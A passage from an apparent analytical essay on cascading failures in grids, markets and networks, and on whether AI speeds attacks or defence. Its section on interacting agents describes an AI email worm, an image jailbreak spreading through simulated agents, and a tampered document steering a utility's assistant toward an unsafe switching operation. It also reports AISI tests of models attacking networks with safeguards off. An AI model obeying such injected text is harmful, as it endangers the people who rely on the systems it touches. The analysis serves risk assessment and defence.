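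A ransomware attack on Baltimore in May 2019 had wide but shallow effects, almost all of which followed directly from the loss of the city's servers. Criminals locked most of the servers and demanded $80,000. As Ruhl recounts, property sales stopped, residents could not pay their water bills online, and a month later only just over a third of city employees had their computers and email back. The city put the cost of recovery at more than $18 million. The failure went one step further, through a link few planners would have mapped. Employees opened free Gmail accounts as a substitute, but Google's security systems detected many new accounts from one network and froze them, so the workaround briefly failed too.

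These findings support the fourth premise of Jones's argument, that failures can coincide or spread, but they limit what the argument can prove. Most failures cause few others, and most of those that cross into another sector stop there. An argument about catastrophe therefore has to rely on the rare long cascades. In the power records, these are far more common than an average λ would suggest, but they usually stop well short of the whole grid. Anyone who claims that the failure of one essential service would bring down all the others needs to show why that cascade would be exceptional. Failures are most likely to spread widely when they begin in electricity or communications, because so many other services depend on them directly.

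### Interacting AI agents

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks using other software, such as email or a company's databases. They could become a new route for cascades because one agent's output may be another agent's instructions. A false claim or malicious command can then pass from one agent to the next, as excess load does between power lines.

Laboratory experiments have shown that harmful instructions can spread in this way. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi (2024) built an "AI worm", an email containing text that made an AI email assistant copy the same text into its own messages. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs and could store and share images. They placed a specially altered image in one agent's memory. The image made agents produce harmful output and pass the image on, and it reached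 nearly all the agents in about thirty rounds.

Gu and colleagues also calculated that such an infection would die out if agents recovered, for instance by detecting and deleting the image, faster than they infected others. This is the same boundary as λ = 1 in the branching model. Their experiment used identical copies of a model that is weak by today's standards, and the agents chatted constantly with random partners. In a real company, agents differ from one another, exchange messages mostly with a few others and may need a person's approval before they act. Each of these differences could reduce λ, though agents built on the same underlying model would still be vulnerable to the same attack.

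The spread of such a failure into critical infrastructure is more conjectural. Thapa and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an electricity company's AI assistant reads a technical document that an attacker has altered. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching operation, and a tired operator under time pressure accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The operation puts more stress on neighbouring parts of the grid, while other automated tools reuse the false information and delay the repair. Every step is plausible, but Thapa and colleagues present the example in a review of other research and do not estimate how often one step would lead to the next.

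*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) considers cases with no attacker. In one scenario, AI agents trade electricity for households and companies. If many agents respond to a price in the same way, they could all buy or sell at once and make the market unstable, even though each is doing its job correctly. The paper identifies such risks by constructing scenarios and describes the study of them as only beginning.

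To turn these scenarios into estimates, researchers would need records like those electricity companies keep for their lines. The records would have to show when an agent made an error, which other agents or people acted on it, and who stopped it. They would also have to separate errors that agents passed to one another from errors that agents made independently because they shared a model. Otherwise, the resulting λ would have the same flaw as one measured during a storm. Agents might also lower λ by catching one another's mistakes, as communications did for the power grid in simulations by Korkali and colleagues.

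## Why failures outrun the response

Whether a spreading failure becomes a disaster depends partly on how long people take to stop it. If the damage doubles every d hours and a response takes effect after T hours, then:

Damage at time T = initial damage × 2^(T/d)

If the damage doubles every hour (d = 1 hour), it grows 1,024-fold during a ten-hour response but only 32-fold during a five-hour response. Halving the response time T therefore prevents about 97% of the damage. Making the failure spread half as fast has the same effect, because the growth depends only on the ratio of T to d.

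T includes the time it takes to notice the failure, work out what is happening, decide what to do and carry out the repair. The damage grows throughout, so in this example an hour saved at any stage halves the final damage.

The formula holds only while the propagation rate λ is above 1. Below that, a slow response does little harm. Even when λ is above 1, d is rarely constant. In both blackouts described below, d shrank as the failure went on, so the operators had much less time at the end than the early stages suggested.

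### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems, failures will always outrun the people in charge. He began with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the operators believed it was shut because a control room light showed that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Nobody closed off the leak for more than two hours.

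Perrow classified systems along two dimensions. Interactive complexity means parts affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means one step follows another with little slack, delay or chance to intervene. The table shows where he placed some familiar systems.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Post offices, most factories | Dams, railways, power grids |
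| Complex interactions | Universities, research firms | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |

Perrow thought that a system that was both complex and tightly coupled would sometimes have a serious accident whatever its operators did. In a complex system, small faults will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the operators need time to understand what is happening. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failure develops too quickly for them to do so. A university is complex, but its staff have time to sort out a timetable error. Dams can fail quickly, but in ways that engineers understand. Extra safety devices can't fully solve the problem because they add parts that can interact. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, not because they are frequent.

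Perrow also argued that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need strict procedures and central control. He believed that no organisation could do both well, and recommended that society give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that did seem to manage it, which they called high-reliability organisations. On an American aircraft carrier, a young and constantly changing crew launches and lands jets on a crowded deck, close to fuel and bombs. The researchers found that orders normally followed rank, but when the pace increased, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Any sailor who saw a danger could stop flight operations. The crews also trained constantly and discussed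 their mistakes openly.

The same crew switched between central control and improvisation, which is good evidence against Perrow's dilemma but weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. A carrier crew practises landings every day at sea and learns from each near miss, but a grid operator may work for thirty years without seeing the kind of failure that matters most. The researchers had also chosen organisations with good safety records, so they could not tell whether others had used the same methods and failed.

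Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. In one case, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off instead. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. Sagan concluded that such near misses fitted Perrow's theory better, though a high-reliability theorist would also hope for quick thinking like the officer's.

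Perrow's central claim is hard to test because it gives no accident rate. A failure in a complex, tightly coupled system appears to confirm the theory, and a supporter can attribute fifty years of safe operation to luck. Perrow also provided no scale for measuring complexity or coupling. He excluded Chernobyl, Bhopal and Challenger from his category of normal accidents because he thought bad management explained them.

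The narrower claim that complexity raises the accident rate can be tested. Frederick Wolf compared American oil refineries in 2001 and found that the more complex ones reported more accidental releases of hazardous substances, although they may also have had more equipment that could leak. Airliners are more complex than in 1984, but far fewer flights now end in a fatal accident, which is evidence that management and design can more than compensate for complexity. Perrow was probably right that such systems can never be perfectly safe, but wrong if he meant that good operation makes little difference.

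Kroll and colleagues accept the theory's claim that an accident can happen even when every component works as specified, but reject its claim that disasters mostly come from interactions nobody could have foreseen. In the disasters they review, including Three Mile Island and Fukushima, people knew about the hazards but did not act on them. If this is right, the decisive delay often occurs in the years before an accident. The two blackouts below contain evidence for both explanations.

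### North America, 14 August 2003

The blackout of 2003 began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, and cut power to an area with about 50 million people. The times below come largely from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | Monitoring software at MISO, the regional grid coordinator, stops giving usable results |
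| 13:31 | A 597-megawatt generating unit in northern Ohio shuts down |
| 14:14 | The alarms in FirstEnergy's control room stop working |
| 15:05 | A major power line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:32 | A second major line does the same |
| 15:41 | A third does the same, as smaller lines begin to fail |
| 16:05:57 | Another major line, Sammis–Star, disconnects and the main cascade begins |
| 16:10:36 | Lines and power stations begin to disconnect across Michigan |
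| 16:10:45 | The Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |
| 16:12 | The Northeast has split into several islands, and much of it is dark |

None of the first three events made a blackout inevitable. Losing the generating unit put more load on the lines, but they stayed well within their limits. The grid became insecure at 15:05, meaning that the loss of one more major component could have overloaded the rest. FirstEnergy's operators did not know this, or even that the line was out of service, because their alarms had failed without warning. By 14:54 the main computer and its backup had both stopped. The company's computer staff knew about the fault and were trying to fix it, but for over an hour nobody in the control room realised that the screens were out of date. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a technical report by the body that oversees the reliability of North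 American grids, found that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarms.

MISO should have provided a second check. Its analyst had corrected the software by about 13:00 but forgot to switch its automatic checks back on before going to lunch. A colleague noticed at about 14:40. The software still did not work, because it assumed that a line in southern Ohio was in service when a tree had put it out of service at 14:02. MISO had the system fully running again at 16:04, two minutes before the main cascade.

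The loss of that southern line is the event's best example of Perrow's complexity. The Task Force's simulations showed that it had no significant effect on the flow of electricity around Cleveland. It mattered only because it disrupted a computer that was supposed to warn somebody else. But the overgrown trees that disabled the three Ohio lines were a familiar hazard, as Kroll and colleagues would expect.

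The operators' best chance came in the hour after 15:05. Alison Silverstein, who helped lead the investigation, said that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand in northern Ohio would have kept the problem local, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load and a fortieth of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost in the blackout. The decision would still have been hard, because the operators would have had to deliberately black out several hundred thousand people on what they believed was a fairly normal afternoon.

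The chance to stop the cascade disappeared quickly. The second major line failed 26 minutes after the first, and the third about nine minutes later. By 16:13, more than 500 generating units had shut down. Assuming a constant doubling time would overstate the danger at 15:10 and badly understate it at 16:10. It is more useful for operators to know how much time is left before the cascade becomes too large to stop. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* reports that Spencer Abraham, then the US energy secretary, called the blackout largely preventable but said that past a certain size "nothing could have been done" to contain it.

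The main cascade took about six minutes. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, about a thousand times as long, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The Task Force cites cost estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the United States alone.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

During the 2003 North American blackout, operators had an hour to act but didn't know they needed to. During the 2025 blackout in Spain, operators had less than 90 seconds.

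The cause was excessive voltage. In a grid that uses alternating current, some energy moves back and forth without doing useful work. Engineers call this reactive power, and equipment that absorbs it helps to lower the voltage. Some of this equipment sits in power stations. Grid operators also have devices called shunt reactors, which they can connect when the voltage is too high. (They have nothing to do with nuclear reactors.)

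ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts that published its final report in March 2026. The panel's slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the full report, give this sequence:

| Spanish time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage swing back and forth, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
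| 12:19–12:22 | Slower swings affect the whole continental grid |
| 12:32:00 | The voltage in Spain begins to rise quickly |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
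| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The whole system collapses |

Operators in Spain and France stopped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting power lines. But this left many lines carrying less electricity, and a lightly loaded line tends to raise the voltage. The voltage was still within its permitted range, so the grid looked normal again at about 12:30.

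Then some large wind and solar plants reduced their output. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to the electricity they generated, regardless of the voltage. As they produced less, they also absorbed less, and the voltage rose. When it rose far enough, plants disconnected to protect their equipment and stopped absorbing reactive power altogether. This raised the voltage further and disconnected more plants. The first two large losses were 19 seconds apart, and the third came about one second later.

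Spain's operators had equipment that could have helped, but at 12:32 they had connected only about 58% of their shunt-reactor capacity. This was partly because they had disconnected some reactors during the swings, when the voltage was briefly low. A person had to decide to reconnect them and then do it. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Once the Granada transformer had disconnected, only automatic equipment could have acted in time, so the operators' last realistic chance was in the ten minutes after the swings ended, when nothing seemed urgent.

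Automatic equipment responded fast enough, but it was designed for a different emergency. Both countries' defence plans disconnect customers when the grid has too little generation. The plans worked as intended but did not stop the collapse, because the underlying problem was too much voltage. Disconnecting customers does not fix excess voltage and can make it worse by reducing the load on the lines.

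Even Europe's rules for classifying incidents were suited to slower failures than the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (gruizlegal, 2026) reprints a section of the final report explaining that high voltage counts as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, but in Spain it lasted 16 seconds.

The 2025 blackout fits Perrow's theory better than the 2003 blackout does. A remedy for one problem helped to cause another, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the result as the first event of its kind. The panel found no single cause, and the cause of some early losses is still unknown. Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected, but nobody could observe how many at the time.

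But several of the weaknesses were known or easy to find. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, but some generators had to stay connected only up to that voltage, which left no margin. Some plants had set their protection to disconnect earlier than the rules allowed. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, points out that the Spanish grid operator had already identified the problem with wind and solar plants and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules. The response to that hazard was therefore under way, but it was years too slow for a failure that lasted seconds.

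The lines to neighbouring countries shortened the recovery. ENTSO-E (2025) dates the first reconnection to France to 12:44, eleven minutes after repowering could begin, and the link to Morocco to 13:04. Portugal had to start alone, and its two power stations that can start without outside electricity succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after failed attempts. The transmission grid was fully restored in Portugal at 00:22 and in Spain at about 04:00. The collapse had taken 27 seconds from the first large loss, while the full recovery took more than 15 hours.

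Part of this difference is unavoidable. Thousands of protective switches can act independently at the same moment, but restoration has to happen in order. Most power stations need electricity to start. Operators must then match supply to demand in each small island of the grid and synchronise islands before connecting them. Restoration therefore resembles a series system, in which one failed start can hold up a region. In Spain, several regional attempts to restart failed, and neighbouring areas had to supply the power instead. Telephone systems at some generators and local distribution companies also failed, which made the work harder to coordinate.

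The fast disconnections also helped protect equipment. A generator that stays connected through a dangerous voltage may be badly damaged, and a large transformer can take a year or more to replace. Shutting down in a fraction of a second turns a possible outage of months into one of hours. Slower protection would give operators more time but put the machines they need for the recovery at some risk.

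### A crash that reversed itself

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell almost as abruptly as the Spanish grid had failed, but they recovered most of the loss within the hour. Prices were already down about 4% that day when, at 2:32 p.m., a fund manager's computer program began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. It had sold about 35,000 by 2:45. Buyers withdrew over the same period, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that offers to buy a large fund tracking the same index had dropped to a quarter of their morning level.

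At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Traders could still place or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades (IFM, 2011). Prices stabilised as soon as trading resumed and then began to rise, according to the official findings quoted in Mother Jones' *What caused flash crash* (2010). By about 3 p.m. most shares had recovered, and the main indices ended the day about 3% down.

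The original program kept selling into a rising market until 2:51, so its sales alone cannot explain the final plunge. Falling prices had been driving buyers away, which made prices fall further, and the five-second pause was enough to interrupt this loop. Buyers might have returned anyway, attracted by the low prices, but slides that the regulators prepared later that month, SEC and CFTC (2010), also date the rebound to the pause. Some shares kept falling after 2:45 despite the pause, and a few sold for a penny.

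| Event | Fast phase | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | 6 minutes | Up to 4 days, and over a week in parts of Ontario |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 27 seconds | About 12 hours in Portugal and 15 in Spain |
| American shares, 2010 | About 5 minutes | Under an hour |

The share prices recovered quickly because nothing physical had stopped working, so they could rise as soon as buyers were willing to pay more. The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 of that day's most extreme trades, whereas a grid operator cannot cancel a blackout. The speed of a failure is therefore a poor guide to how long its effects will last.

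A fast failure in the same market can also do permanent harm. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the last one. Before trading began, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. When the market opened, old code on the eighth server began sending millions of unintended orders. The firm's engineers misdiagnosed the cause and removed the new code from the other seven servers, which spread the fault to them. Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, and a competitor soon bought the firm.

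### Whether AI gives people more time

AI can reduce T by helping people notice and diagnose a failure sooner, but it can also reduce d by making failures spread faster. Suppose a response takes ten hours, five to find the problem and five to fix it, while the damage doubles every hour. If AI found the problem instantly, the damage would grow 32-fold instead of 1,024-fold. But if AI also made the damage double every half hour, it would again grow 1,024-fold.

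Thapa and colleagues expect AI to speed up both failures and the response to them in critical infrastructure. They warn that attackers will leave defenders less time to respond and that automated decisions may happen too quickly for people to oversee, but they also recommend detection at machine speed. Their framework is conceptual and includes no measurements to show which effect is larger.

A warning helps only if someone responds to it. Some of the best measurements of AI detection come from hospitals, where sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, becomes harder to treat with every hour of delay. Roy Adams, Suchi Saria and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a machine-learning system that warns of sepsis, at five American hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged, the death rate in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower for those whose doctor or nurse confirmed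 the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients. The study was not a randomised trial, and some of the researchers had a financial interest in the system.

Other systems have done much worse. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic on about 27,700 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all admitted patients. Staff who receive that many false alarms may learn to ignore them, so a poor detector can slow the response. Both systems are much older than today's leading models, and their results are better evidence of how hospitals use warnings than of what AI can now detect.

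AI has already made it much faster to write repairs for software flaws. In the final of a competition run by DARPA in August 2025, automated systems searched large programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. They found 54 and repaired 43, and took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair. But writing a repair is seldom the slowest step. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to install half of the available fixes for flaws that attackers were known to be using. Organisations have to test a fix first, and installing it may mean stopping a machine that a factory or hospital needs. Jones's argument about weak links therefore applies to the response as well as to the economy. If writing the repair took a week and installing it took eight, an AI that wrote it in an hour would shorten the total by only about a ninth.

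Attackers face fewer such delays. The security company Mandiant estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and 2019, but only five days in 2023. Most of that drop came before AI could do much of the work, so it isn't evidence that AI has reduced the time defenders have to respond. An attacker also needs only one working method and one unrepaired machine, while a defender has to repair every machine. Where installing repairs is the slow step, faster AI on both sides probably favours the attacker for now.

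The two blackouts suggest that AI would help most when operators have time to act but don't understand what is happening. FirstEnergy had more than an hour to act, and its main problem was that nobody had put the evidence together. A system that compared the silent alarms with the failing lines and the computer staff's repair work might have warned the operators by 15:10, when cutting off some customers could still have contained the failure. In Spain, even a perfect diagnosis at 12:32:57 would have left a person 27 seconds to read it and connect the reactors by hand. The panel there recommends that grid operators fit the reactors with automatic switches, which are much simpler than AI.

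## Deliberate attack on weak points

An attacker chooses which parts of a system to disable, whereas nobody chose which power lines would touch trees in Ohio in 2003. Much of the arithmetic that engineers use for accidents therefore does not hold for attacks. If only one of a system's 1,000 parts is essential, a random failure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting it, but an attacker who knows the system can target it. Backups also protect less against attacks. A part and its backup seldom fail together if their failures are independent, but an attacker who can disable one can often disable the other at about the same time.

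### Random and targeted damage

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, simulated damage to two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links. In the other, most nodes had only a few links while a small number of hubs had a great many, as in an airline network. They removed nodes at random to simulate failure, or starting with the best connected to simulate attack, and measured the average number of steps between two remaining nodes.

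In the network with hubs, losing 5% of the nodes at random made no difference to the average path length between nodes, because nearly all the lost nodes had few connections. Removing the best-connected 5% doubled it, and removing the top 18% or so broke the network into fragments. In the evenly wired network, targeted removal did little more damage than random removal, because no node mattered much more than the rest. *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks* reports a similar result from simulations of networks with hubs, in which removing the best-connected 2% of nodes halved a measure of how directly nodes could reach one another.

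Albert and colleagues repeated the test on a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random did not change the average distance between those that remained, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. Removing about 3% of the nodes, again starting with the best connected, broke the network into disconnected pieces.

That 3% would be hard to achieve, because each node on the map was an entire network, such as a telephone company's, and an attacker would have had to shut down almost 190 of the best-connected ones at once. The hubs on a map may also not be the parts that matter most. John Doyle and colleagues objected in 2005 that an internet router can handle either many slow connections or a few fast ones, so the routers with the most connections tend to serve local customers at the edge of the network. The analysis in the review *Statistical mechanics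 of complex networks* covers only the wiring, not how traffic shifts after a loss. That shift could make the damage worse, as in Motter and Lai's overload model, or milder. *Least Effort Strategies for Cybersecurity* cites evidence that targeted losses do less harm when internet carriers cooperate more in connecting their networks.

An attacker therefore needs to know how a system works as well as how its parts connect. Defenders usually know this better, and if a system has only a few hubs, they can concentrate their spending on those.

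### One way in, many steps after

Security specialists often say that a defender must protect every point while an attacker needs only one. This is true of the initial break-in. If a company has 100 entry points and each has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%, by the same formula used for a series system.

Getting in seldom achieves the attacker's aim, however. A thief with a bank employee's password still has to find the system that holds the balances, gain the power to change them, get past the bank's checks and destroy the backup copies. If an attack needs five steps after entry and the defenders have a 30% chance of noticing each one, the attacker finishes unnoticed only about 17% of the time. The defenders need to notice only one step to stop the attack, provided that they can act on what they notice.

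In Jones's example of hacking the financial system, the attacker therefore also depends on a chain of steps. Suppose an attack has ten necessary steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each. The whole attack succeeds about 0.1% of the time. If AI makes five of the steps certain, the chance rises only to about 3%, because each of the other five still has a 50% chance of failing. The strongest objection to the idea that AI will bring harm early is that, by Jones's own reasoning, weak links could delay destruction just as they delay growth.

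But 3% is still a large increase. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the harm from misuse of AI with this formula:

Expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If AI raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from about 0.1% to about 3%, expected harm increases 32-fold, even if attacks are no more frequent. Without AI, it would take about 710 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. With AI, it would take about 22. Those attempts could come from one persistent attacker or from many unconnected ones.

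An attacker can also complete some steps by any of several routes. Anterola and colleagues point out that such a step fails only if every route fails. With three independent routes, each with a 50% chance of success, the attacker has an 87.5% chance of completing the step. The table applies these replies to the ten-step attack.

| Ten-step attack | Success per attempt | Attempts for an even chance |
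|---|---|---|
| 50% at every step | 0.1% | 710 |
| Five steps certain, five at 50% | 3.1% | 22 |
| The same, but two of the uncertain steps have three routes | 9.6% | 7 |
| 80% at every step | 10.7% | 7 |

The last row shows that moderately improving every step can help an attacker more than perfecting half of the steps. The objection is therefore strong only if AI barely improves some steps.

Averages can also mislead, because someone who is good at one step is often good at the next. Suppose that one attacker in ten has a 95% chance at each step and the other nine have 45%. The average chance per step is still 50%, but about 6% of attacks succeed, sixty times as many as before, and the skilled minority carries out nearly all of the successful ones.

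All these figures hold only if one failed attempt doesn't make the next one harder. In practice, a failure may alert the defenders or lead to an arrest. Repetition helps attackers most when attempts are anonymous and require few resources, which is often true of hacking but much less true of biological attacks.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best experimental test in biology is the randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading AI models of the time, with some safety filters switched off.

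Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce that difference. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and they tended to get further through the other tasks before failing. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

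The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people in either group finished. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The result surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's organisers, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

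One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skills that people cannot learn from text. That would fit the results of Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, where novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet on biology problems solved at a computer. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) reviewed such studies in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and concluded that AI helps mainly with digital tasks, while physical work remains a substantial barrier.

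But some of the failures in the trial had little to do with manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), reviewed participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one of the core tasks, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, but only 29 of them ended up with a workable plan, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found the right plan may also have been more capable. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger effect.

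Nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The existing trial supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and it tested only novices. A trained team might gain more from AI because its members would recognise bad advice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience as a safeguard, because some forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

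Laboratory skill is only one link in the attacker's chain, so we would expect an improvement in it to raise the overall risk by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found AI had made laboratory success five times as likely, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double. This forecast is a guess, and Anterola and colleagues note that there are too few real attacks to check any such estimate against. They also expect laboratory automation to turn some physical barriers into computing problems, so their protection may not last.

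### Tests of AI hacking

Nearly every step in hacking is done at a computer, so AI could improve the attacker's chances throughout the chain. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this by letting models attack simulated company networks without human help.

| AISI test in 2026 | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Small, weakly defended company network, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
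| The same network | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Simulated industrial control system, 7 steps | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |
| The same hardened network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

An earlier version of Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step attack in only three of ten attempts. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, the success rate per step would have risen from about 96.3% to 98.4%, which is enough to double the chance of completing the whole attack. These samples are small, however. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model that succeeds in two of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

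In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that AISI now estimated the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, rather than every 8 as it had previously estimated. The newest models were already ahead of the faster trend.

The result for the hardened network came in December. This network had stronger protection, and AISI had not planted a route through it, so the models had to find their own. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 22 attempts would cost less than $4,000.

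The test was still easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards, nobody was watching the network, one important protection was disabled for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no real users. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports.

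An attacker who controls a company's computers may not be able to stop its pumps or generators. They may still need to understand the equipment, override its safety devices and prevent staff from running it by hand. The industrial test covers some of this extra work, but only in a seven-step simulation. There is therefore much stronger evidence that AI can break into networks than that it can cause a long blackout.

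### An attack that escaped its target

An attack on a weak point can do its worst damage in places the attacker did not choose. On 27 June 2017, hackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to send out destructive software known as NotPetya. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. It spread automatically between connected computers and soon reached companies around the world, including some in Russia.

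The attackers needed only one supplier to reach thousands of Ukrainian organisations, and the software then spread abroad through the internal networks of multinational companies. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The drug company Merck put its loss at $870 million, FedEx at about $400 million and the Danish shipping company Maersk at up to $300 million.

Maersk handled nearly a fifth of the world's container shipping. Andy Greenberg's account in *Wired* (2018) traces its infection to an office in Odessa, where staff had installed M.E.Doc on a single computer. The infection soon disrupted 17 of the company's 76 port terminals. Gates stayed shut, lorries queued for miles, and customers could not book new shipments.

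Maersk had about 150 servers around the world that recorded who could use its network, and each kept a copy of the others' data. These copies would have protected the company if one server had failed, but NotPetya wiped nearly all of them at once. The only surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the server before the attack. Employees carried its data to Britain, and the company used it to rebuild the network.

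Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, although some staff worked on the recovery for nearly two months. Meanwhile, employees took bookings by hand and through private messaging accounts, and the company said its shipping volume fell by only about 20%. People had found substitutes for a part that seemed essential, but the recovery also depended on a chance power cut in Ghana.

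NotPetya is evidence that an attack can spread far beyond its target, but not that such an attack would bring down civilisation. Most companies escaped, and those that were hit could usually recover because their ships, factories and staff were unharmed. The attack also shows that an attacker's intentions don't reliably limit the damage, since even a government that wants to hurt only one country may be unable to keep its software there.

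### When equal access to AI favours the defender

Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws first. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when both sides invest more, the attacker often gains at first and the defender gains later. When both sides search a program only a little, the attacker is likely to find some flaws that the defender missed. But the number of flaws is limited, so if both search thoroughly, they find nearly all the same ones, and the defender can repair them before the attacker uses them.

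A simple example shows why the repairs matter as much as the search. Suppose that a program has ten flaws and that each side has the same chance, p, of finding each one. The defender repairs a share, r, of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them. The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is:

1 − (1 − p(1 − rp))¹⁰

The table gives illustrative results rather than Garfinkel and Dafoe's own figures.

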